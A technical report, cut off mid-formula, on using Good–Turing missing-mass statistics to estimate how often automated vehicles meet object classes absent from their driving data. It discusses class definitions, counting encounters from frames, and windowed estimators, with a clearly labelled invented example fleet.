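# Estimating how often a vehicle will meet an object class absent from its driving data

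## The question and the statistical idea behind the answer

Companies that develop automated vehicles record the objects their test fleets meet on the road, such as cars, cyclists, traffic cones and occasionally horses. However long they record, the data will lack some classes of object that exist on those roads. The question is how often a vehicle will meet one of them. For example, after 100,000 miles of recorded driving, what is the chance that the next object belongs to a class the data lack, and how many miles will a vehicle usually travel before it meets such an object?

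The missing classes have left no trace in the data, but the number of classes that appear only once or twice is evidence about how much has not appeared. Statisticians have used this idea to give a partial answer since the 1940s, starting with work on animal species and German naval ciphers. Researchers have since applied it to types of driving scenario and to other machine-learning data, but nobody appears to have published such an estimate for object classes from real driving. In closely related work, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses the same statistics to estimate how much of what a deployed machine-learning system encounters is backed by too few examples, or none.

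### How a vehicle comes to have a fixed list of classes

People choose the object categories for a vehicle's perception software before training it. Annotators then mark every object in those categories in recorded camera images or laser scans, and a neural network learns to reproduce the marks. The trained detector can only assign objects to those categories. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) report in *Beyond Known Objects* that most deployed detectors still work this way.

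One example is the nuScenes dataset, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) describe picking 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand, partly to catch rare classes such as ambulances and animals. Annotators labelled objects of 23 classes, but the dataset's detection task uses only 10 of them. Even among the labelled classes, the most common has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the rarest.

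Other teams drew up their class lists differently. Caesar and colleagues count 4 classes in the Waymo Open Dataset and 152 in Mapillary Vistas. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) count 23 in the Waymo data because they use the categories for labelling individual laser points, while Caesar and colleagues use those for boxes drawn around whole objects. The number of classes on a road therefore depends partly on who is counting, so an estimate of the unseen ones needs a stated rule for telling one class from another.

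Yan and colleagues' own dataset includes ladders, shopping carts and office chairs recorded on and beside the road. A detector with a closed list of classes may label such an object as a known class or miss it. According to Zhang and colleagues, deployed systems often compensate with redundant sensors and cautious fallbacks such as an emergency stop.

Datasets of this kind test whether software copes with a strange object when one is present. They are a poor guide to how often such objects appear, since the researchers placed some of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) come nearer to a frequency in *CODA*. They searched about a million scenes from Chinese cities for unusual objects in or near the vehicle's path and kept 1,057 scenes, roughly 0.1%. But "unusual" mostly meant outside the common classes of existing benchmarks, as dogs and strollers are. A fleet may have recorded a thousand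 dogs and still run a detector with no dog category, and its engineers can fix that by retraining on data they already have. This report is about classes that are missing from the recordings.

The answer also depends on where the vehicle will drive, so an estimate of the chance of meeting something new means little unless it specifies the roads. The vehicle's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (places, roads, weather, speeds) in which its developer intends it to operate. Moose matter to an estimate for northern Sweden but not to one for Singapore. Li and colleagues found that the mix of the most common classes in their collection differed greatly between scenes from Germany, Singapore and China, though they also selected the scenes somewhat differently for each country.

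### What the data lack, and what they contain

An encounter is one meeting between a vehicle and one physical object, however many camera frames the object appears in. Statisticians often picture such data as draws from an urn of coloured balls, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) does. Each colour is a class, each ball is put back after it is drawn, and some colours have not been drawn yet. The missing mass is the share of balls that have those colours. For a fleet, it is the probability that the next encounter is with a class absent from the data. The novelty rate is the missing mass expressed per mile driven.

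Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give the formal version. Suppose that a class $s$ has probability $p_s$ of being the class of any given encounter, and that the encounters are independent. The chance that $N$ encounters all miss the class is $(1-p_s)^N$, so the expected missing mass is

$$\sum_s p_s (1-p_s)^N$$

Each class adds to the sum its own probability multiplied by the chance that the data missed it. With $N$ = 10,000, a class that makes up one encounter in 1,000 adds almost nothing, because the chance of missing it is about 1 in 22,000. A class that makes up one encounter in 10 million also adds almost nothing, because the vehicle will hardly ever meet it, even though the data have very probably missed it. Classes with probabilities near 1 in 10,000 each add the most, and the data will miss such a class a little more than a third of the time.

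The probabilities are unknown, so the sum can't be evaluated directly, but the data do supply counts. A singleton is a class met exactly once, $f_1$ is the number of singletons, $f_2$ is the number of classes met exactly twice, and so on. These numbers are called the frequencies of frequencies, a term from I. J. Good's *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). If a short log holds 400 cars, 60 cyclists, 2 horses, 1 ladder and 1 sofa, then $f_1$ = 2, and $f_2$, $f_{60}$ and $f_{400}$ are each 1. The log does not show $f_0$, the number of classes met zero times. Adding $f_0$ to the number of classes in the log gives the species richness, which is the total number of classes that exist in the operational design domain.

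### How many classes are unseen, and how often one will turn up

Species richness, the total number of classes, is easy to confuse with missing mass, the probability that the next object belongs to a class absent from the data. The mistake matters because the number of missing classes, whether two or 200, does not determine how often a vehicle will meet one.

In a made-up example, two fleets in different regions have each logged 10,000 encounters. The first fleet's data lack 200 classes, each of which makes up one encounter in 10 million. Together these classes make up 200 in 10 million encounters, so the fleet will meet a novel object about once in 50,000 encounters. The second fleet's data lack only two classes, but each makes up one encounter in 10,000. This fleet will meet a novel object about once in 5,000 encounters, ten times as often as the first, with a hundredth as many missing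 classes. The second case is plausible, because two given classes that rare will both be absent from a log of 10,000 encounters about one time in seven.

Real data show the same gap between number and probability. Good took a sample of 43,989 words of American newspaper English, which contained 6,001 different words, and imagined a foreigner who learns all 6,001. Good estimated that about 6.7% of the words this person then read would be new. A reader who skipped every word that occurred only once in the sample would learn just 3,025 words, about half the vocabulary, and would not know about 11.6% of the words in later reading, an increase of about five percentage points.

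For assessing a vehicle's risk, the probability of meeting an unseen object class is usually more useful than the number of unseen classes, because a class that is never met causes no harm. The severity of an encounter is a separate matter, and a rare class can be dangerous. The number of unseen classes matters more to someone planning data collection, who wants to know how long the list of classes may grow.

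### From butterflies and ciphers to a formula

The entomologist A. Steven Corbet had a collection of 620 species of Malayan butterflies, of which 118 had turned up once, 74 twice and 44 three times. He had stopped collecting every specimen of a species after the first 24, so the counts for common butterflies are incomplete. The statistician R. A. Fisher found a mathematical series that described the butterfly counts. In *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943) also tested the series on other insects. C. B. Williams supplied moths from a light trap at the Rothamsted research station in England. Over four years the trap had caught 15,609 moths from 240 species, 35 of which appeared once.

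At about the same time, Alan Turing had a similar problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. German naval operators picked three-letter groups from a book and enciphered them with one of nine tables, and the codebreakers needed to work out which table was in use. Zabell (2023) explains in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that they decoded the groups with each table in turn and checked whether the results were groups that operators tended to choose. With 17,576 possible groups and little data, the raw frequency of a rare group was a poor guide to its probability. Turing's solution used the frequencies of frequencies. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, published it in 1953 with Turing's permission, but wrote about animal species and did not mention codebreaking. The connection with the naval cipher became public only in 2000. Turing's own argument for the formula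 has not survived. Good (1979) recalled in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that it used an urn, but according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) he had forgotten the details.

### Why singletons are informative

A fleet that met one horse-drawn cart in a year could easily have met none. If its record contains many classes seen only once, there are probably other classes, about as rare, that the fleet missed.

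Two logs, again invented, each contain 10,000 encounters and 50 classes. In the first, every class appears at least 20 times. A class still missing from that log is probably much rarer than any class in it, and the next drive will most likely bring nothing new. In the second, 25 classes appear exactly once. That fleet is still meeting rare classes by chance, so it will probably meet more new ones. The formula for the expected missing mass supports this, because the classes that contribute most to it have a probability of about one in $N$, and classes of that rarity are also the most likely to appear exactly once.

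The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new species is the number of singletons divided by the number of encounters. Good applied it to Williams's moths and estimated that about 35 in 15,609 moths in the population, or one in about 450, belonged to species absent from the trap. The standard error on the 35 was 5, or perhaps 8 to be cautious. The counts gave a usable figure for this chance but hardly any information about the total number of species. Fisher's series fitted the catch well, and with a cut-off added it was also compatible with a total of 1,000 species, provided that the rarest made up about one moth in a million million. Good called that an unjustifiable extrapolation and described such totals as "largely metaphysical" in most applications.

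The method needs almost no assumptions about how common the various classes are, but it does need the encounters to resemble random draws from the roads in question. A fleet that drives around one car park for a year will record very few singletons, however many other classes there are on the motorway outside. The number of singletons should also not be tiny, and Good noted that the results apply better the larger it is.

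### An invented data set

The worked example here uses made-up counts because there are no published counts of this kind from real driving. A hypothetical fleet has driven 100,000 miles within one operational design domain. Its staff have logged every encounter and assigned each one to a class under a single written rule.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 |
| Encounters ($N$) | 1,000,000 |
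| Distinct classes met | 240 |
| Classes met exactly once ($f_1$) | 30 |
| Classes met exactly twice ($f_2$) | 14 |
| Classes met exactly three times ($f_3$) | 9 |

One of the 30 singletons might be a mattress and another an emu. There are as many classes as there were species in Williams's moth catch, and the number of singletons is close to his 35, so counts like these have at least occurred in nature. It is unknown whether a real fleet's counts would look like this.

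## Deciding what counts as an object class

The invented fleet met 30 classes exactly once in a million encounters, so the Good–Turing estimate is that 30 encounters in a million will be with a class absent from the data. At ten encounters per mile, that is one encounter with a new class about every 3,300 miles. The staff sorted objects into classes by a written rule, and a different rule would give a different figure from the same recordings.

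### Splitting one label

Suppose that one of the fleet's 240 classes is "other object", and that the recordings show its 25 encounters were with 25 different things, including a wheelbarrow and a kayak. If the staff give each of them its own class, the log still has a million encounters, but it now has 264 classes and 55 singletons. The estimate rises from 30 to 55 in a million, and the expected distance between novel objects falls from about 3,300 miles to about 1,800, even though the vehicles met the same objects.

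The 55 is easier to interpret than the 30. It estimates how often the fleet will meet a kind of object it has not met before. The 30 depends on how the staff sorted odd objects, because they gave some a class of their own and put others under "other object". If they had put every odd object under "other object", nothing could count as new, and the missing mass would be zero by definition.

Splitting classes never reduces the number of singletons. A class met once still yields one singleton, and a class met several times may split into some that were met once. The estimate can range from zero, if the only class is "thing", to nearly 100%, if every individual object on the road is its own class and nearly every encounter is therefore a singleton. Splitting classes also never reduces the true missing mass, because an object that is new on a coarse list is also new on any list that subdivides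 it. Estimates from two fleets are therefore comparable only if both fleets used the same class rule.

KITTI, a driving dataset from Germany, has a label of this kind, called "misc". While building CODA, Li and colleagues went through everything under that label by hand and took 399 objects, which fell into six classes. They then needed a "misc" class of their own for objects that annotators could not recognise or found hard to categorise.

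### Classes by everyday name

The simplest rule is to give each object the name people usually use for it. Annotators need little training to apply it, and anyone who later checks the estimate can understand what "mattress" means. The rule also fits the labels most datasets already have.

Ordinary names exist at several levels of generality. A husky is also a dog and an animal. The nuScenes list of Caesar and colleagues has a single class for animals but separate classes for adults, children, construction workers and police officers. Under that list, a moose does not count as a new class if the fleet has already met a dog.

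Synonyms can also split a class. If one annotator writes "sofa" and another writes "couch", a class met twice becomes two singletons. In *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) used free text to label odd objects in 2,000 scenes from five public datasets, and the labels fall into 206 classes. When they score a detector, they accept any name whose meaning is close enough to the label's, as measured by a separate language-and-image model. A fleet operator could merge its labels the same way, but the similarity threshold would then be part of the class rule and would affect the number of singletons.

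An object's name can also leave out what is strange about it. Xia and colleagues' unusual cases include bicycles hanging from the backs of cars and motorcycles under rain covers. These would be named simply as bicycles and motorcycles, which any fleet has met thousands of times.

### Classes that a model finds

Engineers could instead have a model group objects that it represents similarly. The model applies the same rule to every object, including those people have no word for. But the groups may reflect pose or lighting rather than differences that matter to a driver, and they can change whenever the model is retrained. Engineers also have to choose the number of groups, or how different two objects must be to count as different classes.

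The clearest evidence on the effect of that decision concerns traffic scenarios rather than objects. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) sorted three-second scenarios from highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways, into catalogues of different sizes. Each scenario consists of the positions and speeds of one target vehicle and up to eight neighbours. A neural network compresses the scenario into 64 numbers, replaces them with the nearest entry in a catalogue, and attempts to reconstruct the original traffic from that entry. The researchers trained the network with catalogues of 64, 128 and 256 entries on 9,841 scenarios, and kept another 4,217 for testing. The network used every entry in the two smaller catalogues and 253 of the 256 in the largest.

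Scenarios in a good category should lead to the same outcome. The researchers therefore checked whether the target vehicle went on to keep its lane, move left or move right, and measured how mixed these outcomes were within each category.

They then calculated how much data a fleet would need before it had probably seen every category. To allow for an unknown category, they added an imaginary one and chose its probability. They simulated drawing scenarios at random until every category had appeared, and repeated this many times. The last three columns give the number of scenarios that was enough in 95% of the runs.

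| Categories in use | Mixing within categories, test data (0 is pure, 1.585 is fully mixed) | Scenarios needed if the imaginary category is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.56 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 0.53 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 0.35 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Increasing the number of categories from 64 to 253 makes them purer but requires about nine times as much data, assuming an imaginary category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. By this completeness test, the 14,058 scenarios in the training and test sets are complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. Roßberg and colleagues have no measure for choosing the best catalogue size. Accuracy at predicting the next manoeuvre did not help, since it was about the same for all three catalogues.

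The jump from 3,853 to 29,986 may come from a single rare category. A category with one member among 9,841 training scenarios has a frequency of about 1 in 10,000, and it takes roughly three times 10,000 draws to be 95% sure of meeting it. The imaginary category in the last column has a frequency of 1 in 100,000, which is rarer than anything in the catalogues, so it alone sets the answer at about 300,000 for a catalogue of any size.

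These numbers are approximate. The researchers ran 100,000 simulations, but their formula required trillions. They had also balanced the data so that the three manoeuvres were about equally common, so the category frequencies are not those of a real motorway. And the 95% allows for only one unknown category. With 100 unknown categories, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, about five would still be missing after 300,000 scenarios.

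A more basic problem for a Good–Turing estimate is that the network assigns every scenario to its nearest catalogue entry, however odd the scenario is, so it never reports a new category. The calculation assumes a probability for the unknown category, which is the quantity a fleet operator wants to estimate. Training also moves rarely used entries towards nearby scenarios so that more scenarios are assigned to them. This probably distorts the counts of rare categories, which the estimate relies on. A version for objects would need a similarity threshold below which an object starts a new class, and the engineers' choice of threshold would largely determine the number of singletons.

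### Classes by how the vehicle should respond

If object classes depend on how the vehicle should respond, a sofa and an armchair belong in the same class, because the vehicle should brake or steer around either one in its lane. A plastic bag needs a different class from a rock of the same size, because braking hard for a bag can cause a crash.

This rule brings the estimate closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, and it removes distinctions that make no difference. Suppose that 48 of the invented fleet's 55 singletons call for the same response as something it has met many times. Seven singletons remain, and the fleet should expect a novel object about every 14,000 miles instead of every 1,800. (Seven is a small number, and with slightly different luck it could easily have been four or ten.)

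The response rule also separates objects that detectors often group together. For the nuScenes detection task, Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. They counted police officers as pedestrians, although an officer directing traffic calls for a different response from an adult waiting to cross. They left out ambulances, animals and debris. These choices make sense for training a detector, but the resulting list omits classes that matter to a driver.

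One objection is that somebody has to list the possible responses in advance, and the most worrying object may need a response nobody thought of. If the list has only a few broad responses, almost any object fits one of them, and the estimated rate of meeting new classes drops towards zero. That would be misleading, because the vehicle can treat a sofa like an armchair only if its software detects the sofa, and a detector trained on armchairs may miss it.

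A vehicle also can't easily work out the right response without knowing what the object is. Xia and colleagues argue that a vehicle needs an accurate description of an object before it can tell whether the object might suddenly move or marks an area as closed. *VOLA* (2026), which trains a model to predict attributes of what is in view instead of class names, shows why class labels are hard to convert into attributes. Its developers decided against deriving the attributes from the class labels in existing datasets and used a driving simulator instead. Those datasets often leave odd objects unlabelled or put them under "static" or "dynamic". The "road" label was also too coarse, since it covers about a third of all pixels in one of the datasets and merges areas that need different attributes.

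A fleet operator that wants response classes will therefore probably have to record the relevant properties itself. I expect the most useful log to contain, for every unusual object, a plain name and a few notes, such as whether it can move by itself and whether hitting it would do damage. Staff can then count singletons by name and by response, and report both estimates. Splitting a class later means watching the recordings again, whereas merging classes is quick. Staff should decide how to group objects into classes before seeing the counts, because anyone free to merge classes afterwards can make the estimate as low as they like.

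### How far a finer division can move the result

*Blind-Spot Mass* contains an extreme example of the effect of class boundaries. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh work mainly with wearable motion sensors that recognise what a person is doing. Their equivalent of a class is a "state", such as walking with the sensor at a certain tilt. If state $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in use and occurs $N_n(x)$ times in $n$ samples, the blind-spot mass is

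$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for states with fewer than $\tau$ samples and 0 otherwise. With $\tau$ = 1, the sum is the missing mass. With $\tau$ = 5, it also includes states that occur one to four times in the data. This extension is sensible because engineers can't do much training with a class that appears only twice.

They tried finer and finer states on PAMAP2, a public dataset of people wearing motion sensors. They took 1,533 five-second windows, covering 14 activities, from two people. Adding the chest sensor's tilt in six bins gave 44 states that occurred in the data. Adding three levels of movement intensity gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, as it must when the same number of windows is spread over more states.

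With $\tau$ = 5, they also report the same blind-spot mass, 0.949, for their own wearable recordings and for 275 hospital admissions, in which the state was the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. They take the match as evidence that sparse coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

Pal and colleagues calculated these values by substituting the observed frequency $N_n(x)/n$ for each $P(x)$, which is not really a Good–Turing estimate, although the abstract describes it as one. The observed frequency is zero for any state that never occurred, so with $\tau$ = 1 this method gives a missing mass of exactly zero for every possible dataset. It therefore cannot estimate the total probability of unseen states, which is what Good and Turing wanted to estimate.

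With $\tau$ = 5 the shortcut matters much less. The hospital value means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times. Good's method estimates the total probability of the classes met exactly $r$ times as $(r+1)f_{r+1}/n$. Summing this for $r$ = 0 to 4 gives the shortcut's total plus the admissions whose code occurred exactly five times. The remaining 14 admissions can include at most one code that occurred exactly five times, so a proper Good–Turing figure would lie between 0.949 and 0.967.

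The match between the two domains is harder to defend. The wearable recordings contain 1,674 windows and 12 activities. If each activity is one state, the activities with fewer than five windows can hold at most 44 windows in total, so the blind-spot mass is below 3%. To reach a blind-spot mass of 0.949, Pal and colleagues divided tilt and intensity more finely. They don't report the number of bins, but the same windows must have ended up in about 400 states or more. Even 78 states, the number in PAMAP2, could not have produced a value much above 20%. A somewhat different grid would have given a different value, so the agreement with hospital diagnoses to three decimal places is probably a coincidence.

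It is also unclear how much harm these blind spots do. A network that recognises walking at one tilt will often recognise it at the next, even with few examples there. Pal and colleagues correctly split overall accuracy into a part for well-covered states and a part for the others, but accuracy on the others is not necessarily low. For a fleet, this is a reason to subdivide a class only where the difference could change what the vehicle detects or does.

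### Why a closed label list cannot reveal a new class

Whichever rule a fleet operator chooses, its annotators must be free to add a class when they meet something new. Many datasets don't allow this. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 1,000 scenes from six American cities, with 30 object categories, 26 of which have at least 6,000 boxes each. Annotators drew ten boxes per second around each object, and a scene lasts 15 seconds, so one object can account for at most 150 boxes. Each of the 26 categories must therefore contain at least 40 different objects, so none is a singleton.

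That leaves four categories that could be singletons. A Good–Turing estimate from these labels would be practically zero however many unlisted classes the streets held, because objects outside the 30 categories are not counted. More mileage would not help, because it would only add objects to the listed categories.

Software with a closed list has the same limitation. Xia and colleagues tested detectors trained on nuScenes on objects from classes absent from that data. In scenes from nuScenes itself, every closed-list detector had a recall of 0.00 for those objects. YOLO-World, which accepts class names as text, reached about 10%. The zeros partly reflect the scoring, which required approximately the right name as well as the right location. Some closed-list detectors may have located an object but labeled it a car. Either way, running such a detector over a fleet's archive will not find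 any new classes.

### What the public datasets offer

To support a Good–Turing estimate for object classes, a public dataset would need an open class list, scenes that resemble ordinary driving, and a way to count physical objects instead of video frames. Expressing the result per mile also requires knowing how far the vehicles drove.

Datasets with the most unusual objects tend to represent ordinary driving poorly. *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) contains just over 200 dashcam videos of road hazards, including kangaroos and wild boars, with more than 100,000 annotations of vehicles and 40,000 of animals. Hardly any road has two animals for every five vehicles, and because the annotations are counted in each frame, one animal can be counted hundreds of times. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that the hazards have written descriptions, which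 someone could sort into classes by name.

| Dataset | Source | Classes | Size | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Caesar and colleagues | 23, of which 10 are left for detection after merging and dropping | 1,000 scenes from 242 km of driving | Closed list, hand-picked scenes |
| Argoverse 2, sensor data | Wilson and colleagues | 30, of which 26 count in evaluation | 1,000 scenes | Closed list, hand-picked scenes |
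| CODA | Li and colleagues | 34 | 5,937 objects in 1,500 scenes | Only scenes with unusual objects |
| OpenAD | Xia and colleagues | 206 | 19,761 objects in 2,000 scenes | Only scenes with unusual objects, full class list kept secret for testing |
| COOOL | AlShami and colleagues | Written descriptions of hazards | Over 200 videos | Videos chosen for hazards, counts by frame |

Dividing the number of singletons in CODA or OpenAD by the number of objects would not give a valid rate, because these datasets leave out the millions of ordinary encounters that belong in the denominator.

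Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) gives a better idea of the mileage. In a trial, its developers used software to search 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations. The software selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. However, the dataset sorts situations by type of problem and puts all foreign objects on the road in one group. A ladder and a mattress would both go there, so the dataset has the same "other object" problem as the invented fleet.

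*SearchAD* (2026) looks like the strongest candidate. It criticises CODA for selecting scenes in advance, which makes rare objects look more common than they are. *SearchAD* instead starts from unfiltered driving data, in which people exhaustively labelled rare objects. Before using it for a Good–Turing estimate, one would still have to check that annotators could add new classes and that repeated images of one object count only once.

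The other possibility is to label ordinary driving from scratch. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) contains 36,204 hours of continuous dashcam footage from 238 countries and territories. It covers routine driving and deliberately excludes crashes, which may remove some rare objects too. Software labelled the objects and tracked them between frames, which helps with counting each object once, but it could only label classes in its vocabulary. People would therefore have to watch a random sample of the footage and write down every kind of object they saw. Since the videos come from YouTube, the sample would represent the drives that people choose to upload, and a fleet with its own continuous recordings could do better.

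## Turning recorded drives into counts of encounters

To calculate a Good–Turing estimate, a fleet operator needs the number of singletons, $f_1$, and the number of encounters, $N$. The vehicles instead record camera images and laser scans several times a second, so a single sofa beside the road can appear in dozens of them. Somebody has to turn these recordings into a list of separate objects, and a mistake in this step can bring the estimate close to zero.

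### From frames to a tally

The conversion has five steps.

1. Tracking software links the images of an object in successive frames into a track.
2. Staff join tracks that belong to one meeting, for example when a lorry hid the object for a second. Each joined track is one encounter.
3. Staff look for encounters with the same physical object, by several vehicles or by one vehicle on different days, and merge them.
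4. They assign each object to a class under the written rule, or open a new class for it.
5. They count the objects in each class, which gives $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on. The total number of objects is $N$.

Estimating a rate per mile does not require merging repeated sightings of every parked car and road sign that a fleet passes daily, which would be a lot of work. A fleet that drives $M$ miles has $N/M$ encounters per mile, and multiplying this by the estimate, $f_1/N$, gives $f_1/M$. The invented fleet's figure of one novel object about every 3,300 miles therefore does not depend on $N$. Staff can concentrate on the classes with only a few encounters, which are few enough to check by hand.

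Counting frames instead of encounters makes the estimate far too low. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the Waymo Open Dataset, in which annotators drew about 12 million boxes in laser scans around 113,000 tracked objects, or roughly 106 boxes per object. In a count of frames, a sofa filmed in 50 frames looks like a class met 50 times, and a class counts as a singleton only if it appears in a single frame. The invented fleet's $f_1$ would fall from 30 to almost nothing, and the estimate would imply that the fleet had no new classes left to meet.

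Tracks are closer to encounters, but not the same. The camera images in the Waymo data have about 254,000 tracks, more than twice as many as the laser scans, even though the camera annotators did not label signs. One reason is that they labelled everything visible, while the laser labels stop at 75 metres. Another is probably that an object gets a new track when it moves from one camera's view to the next. A sofa with two tracks would no longer be a singleton, so step 2 matters most for rare objects.

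Software also makes mistakes when separating objects from one another. *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues, 2022) describes software that groups laser points into objects. The software split the branches of one tree into several objects and merged several traffic cones and a fence into one. The paper's image classifier sometimes gave different results for different frames of the same scene, which is a good reason to assign a class once per object.

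Step 3 is necessary because fleets return to the same streets. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), about 80% of the validation samples in nuScenes and 85% of the test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. A mattress left on a verge for a week could easily appear in three drives. Staff could merge encounters with the same rare class at the same place within, say, two weeks. Something that moves, such as an escaped horse, would take more judgement because it could appear in several places.

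After merging, $f_1/M$ is the rate at which the fleet finds new objects, which is lower than the rate at which its vehicles meet them. If five vehicles pass the mattress, the merged tally includes it as one new object, even though five vehicles had to deal with it.

### Why neighbouring encounters are dependent

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that encounters are independent draws. Even a perfect list of separate objects violates this assumption, because objects on roads come in groups. A vehicle that meets one sheep on a lane will probably meet several more within seconds.

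Suppose one of the invented fleet's 240 classes is sheep, and all 12 encounters with sheep came from one flock. These are 12 different animals, so there is nothing to merge, and the class adds nothing to $f_1$. But the fleet met sheep on only one occasion and could easily have missed them, so the flock is about as informative as a singleton, even though the ordinary estimate doesn't count it as one.

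The bias in the Good–Turing estimate is easier to see if we calculate the estimate another way. We remove each encounter from the data in turn and check whether its class appears in the rest. The share of encounters whose class does not appear is exactly $f_1/N$. Each removed encounter represents the next one, which we have not yet seen. A sheep from the flock represents the next encounter poorly because the other 11 sheep are still in the data.

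The bias can be very large. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, consider a sequence in which each observation repeats the previous one with probability $1-p$ and is otherwise a fresh draw from a huge number of equally common classes. An observation can be a singleton only if it differs from the one before it, so the Good–Turing estimate averages at most $p$. With $p$ = 1/4, the estimate averages at most 25%, while the true missing mass averages at least 75%. A longer record does not close the gap if the classes far outnumber the observations.

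### The windowed Good–Turing estimator

Pananjady and colleagues fix this by removing a stretch of data around each encounter instead of the encounter alone. Their estimator works as follows.

1. Put the encounters in time order and choose a window size $\tau$.
2. For each encounter, set aside the encounter itself and the $\tau-1$ encounters on either side of it.
3. Check whether its class appears in the remaining data. The encounter scores 1 if the class does not appear, and 0 if it does.
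4. Average the scores.

If $X_i$ is the class of encounter $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat M(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{X_i \neq X_k \text{ for every } k \text{ with } |k-i| \ge \tau\}$$

With $\tau$ = 1 this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate. With $\tau$ = 50, all 12 sheep in the flock score 1, and the estimate rises from 30 to 42 in a million if no other class in the invented data is bunched this way. The calculation requires only the first and last position of each class, so it is fast even for millions of encounters.

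The window has to be long enough that the encounters outside it are nearly independent of the one in the middle. The length needed depends on the mixing time, $T_{\text{mix}}$, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting point has little influence on what comes next. Pananjady and colleagues prove their result for Markov chains, sequences in which the next item depends only on the current one. With a window of length $\tau$, about $T_{\text{mix}}\log(N/T_{\text{mix}})$, the mean squared error is at most a constant times $\tau/N$, however many classes exist. No estimator can guarantee an error below a constant times $T_{\text{mix}}/N$ on all such chains, so theirs is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

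This guarantee is weak at the rates that matter on a road. With a million encounters and $\tau$ = 100, the square root of $\tau/N$ is 1%, or 10,000 in a million, while the estimate is 42 in a million. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error is probably far smaller when little probability is missing. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2025), in *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency*, prove a bound that shrinks when the rare classes have little total probability. Their result also applies beyond Markov chains, including to a sequence whose items repeat at random, much like objects in successive video frames.

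A fleet operator will not know the mixing time. Pananjady and colleagues suggest choosing the window from the data, although they prove nothing about this procedure. They split the sequence into thirds and find the share of the last third whose classes are absent from the first. They then calculate the windowed estimate on the first third with $\tau$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on, stopping at the first $\tau$ whose estimate is close enough to that share. In their experiments, "close enough" means a squared difference of at most $\tau$ divided by the length of a third.

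For the invented fleet, that tolerance is about 1,700 in a million at $\tau$ = 1. Any realistic difference between two rates of this size would fall within it, so the procedure would nearly always select the ordinary estimate. Staff would do better to choose the window from what they know about the roads. They could set aside everything that any vehicle in the fleet recorded within a few miles on the same day, although the proofs do not cover this version because they concern a single sequence. Staff can then try larger windows and see whether the estimate levels off. A very large window also sets aside genuine repeat encounters and so raises the estimate, but in a safety argument it is better to overestimate than to underestimate.

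The simulations suggest that levelling off is a reasonable sign. When each observation repeated the previous one half the time, the error did not shrink with more data for $\tau$ = 1 or $\tau$ = 4. It began to shrink at $\tau$ = 8, and larger windows added little error. The best windows were 4, 16 and 64 when the chance of repeating was 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. With independent data, using an unnecessary window barely increased the error.

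Pananjady and colleagues also tested the windowed estimate on the text of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which has 136,092 words, 10,542 of them distinct. English is not a Markov chain, but the estimate stayed close to the truth for stretches of 600 to 19,200 words, and the choice of window made little difference. The missing mass was roughly 10% or more in all of these tests, so they provide little evidence of the estimate's accuracy at 42 in a million.

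A later version, in *Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026), estimates a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next observation in a sequence is new. It sets aside an encounter and the $\tau-1$ after it, but keeps everything before it. Only the first sheep of the flock then scores 1, because each of the others has a sheep before it. The invented fleet's estimate becomes 31 in a million, the rate at which a class turns up for the first time. The earlier figure of 42 in a million also counts the rest of the flock, so it is better for someone who cares about every animal a vehicle could hit.

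### Labelling errors that create false singletons

An annotator who mistakes a wet bin bag for a seal creates a false new class with one member. Even if this happens only once per 100,000 encounters, a million encounters would add ten singletons to the fleet's 30 and raise the estimate by a third.

Microbiologists have the same problem on a much larger scale. They identify microbes by sequencing DNA, and a misread sequence can look like a species that nobody has seen before. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, discard the observed number of singletons and estimate the true number from the classes that appear two, three and four times:

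$$\hat f_1 = \frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3} + 2f_2\left(\frac{f_2}{3f_3} - \frac{f_3}{4f_4}\right)$$

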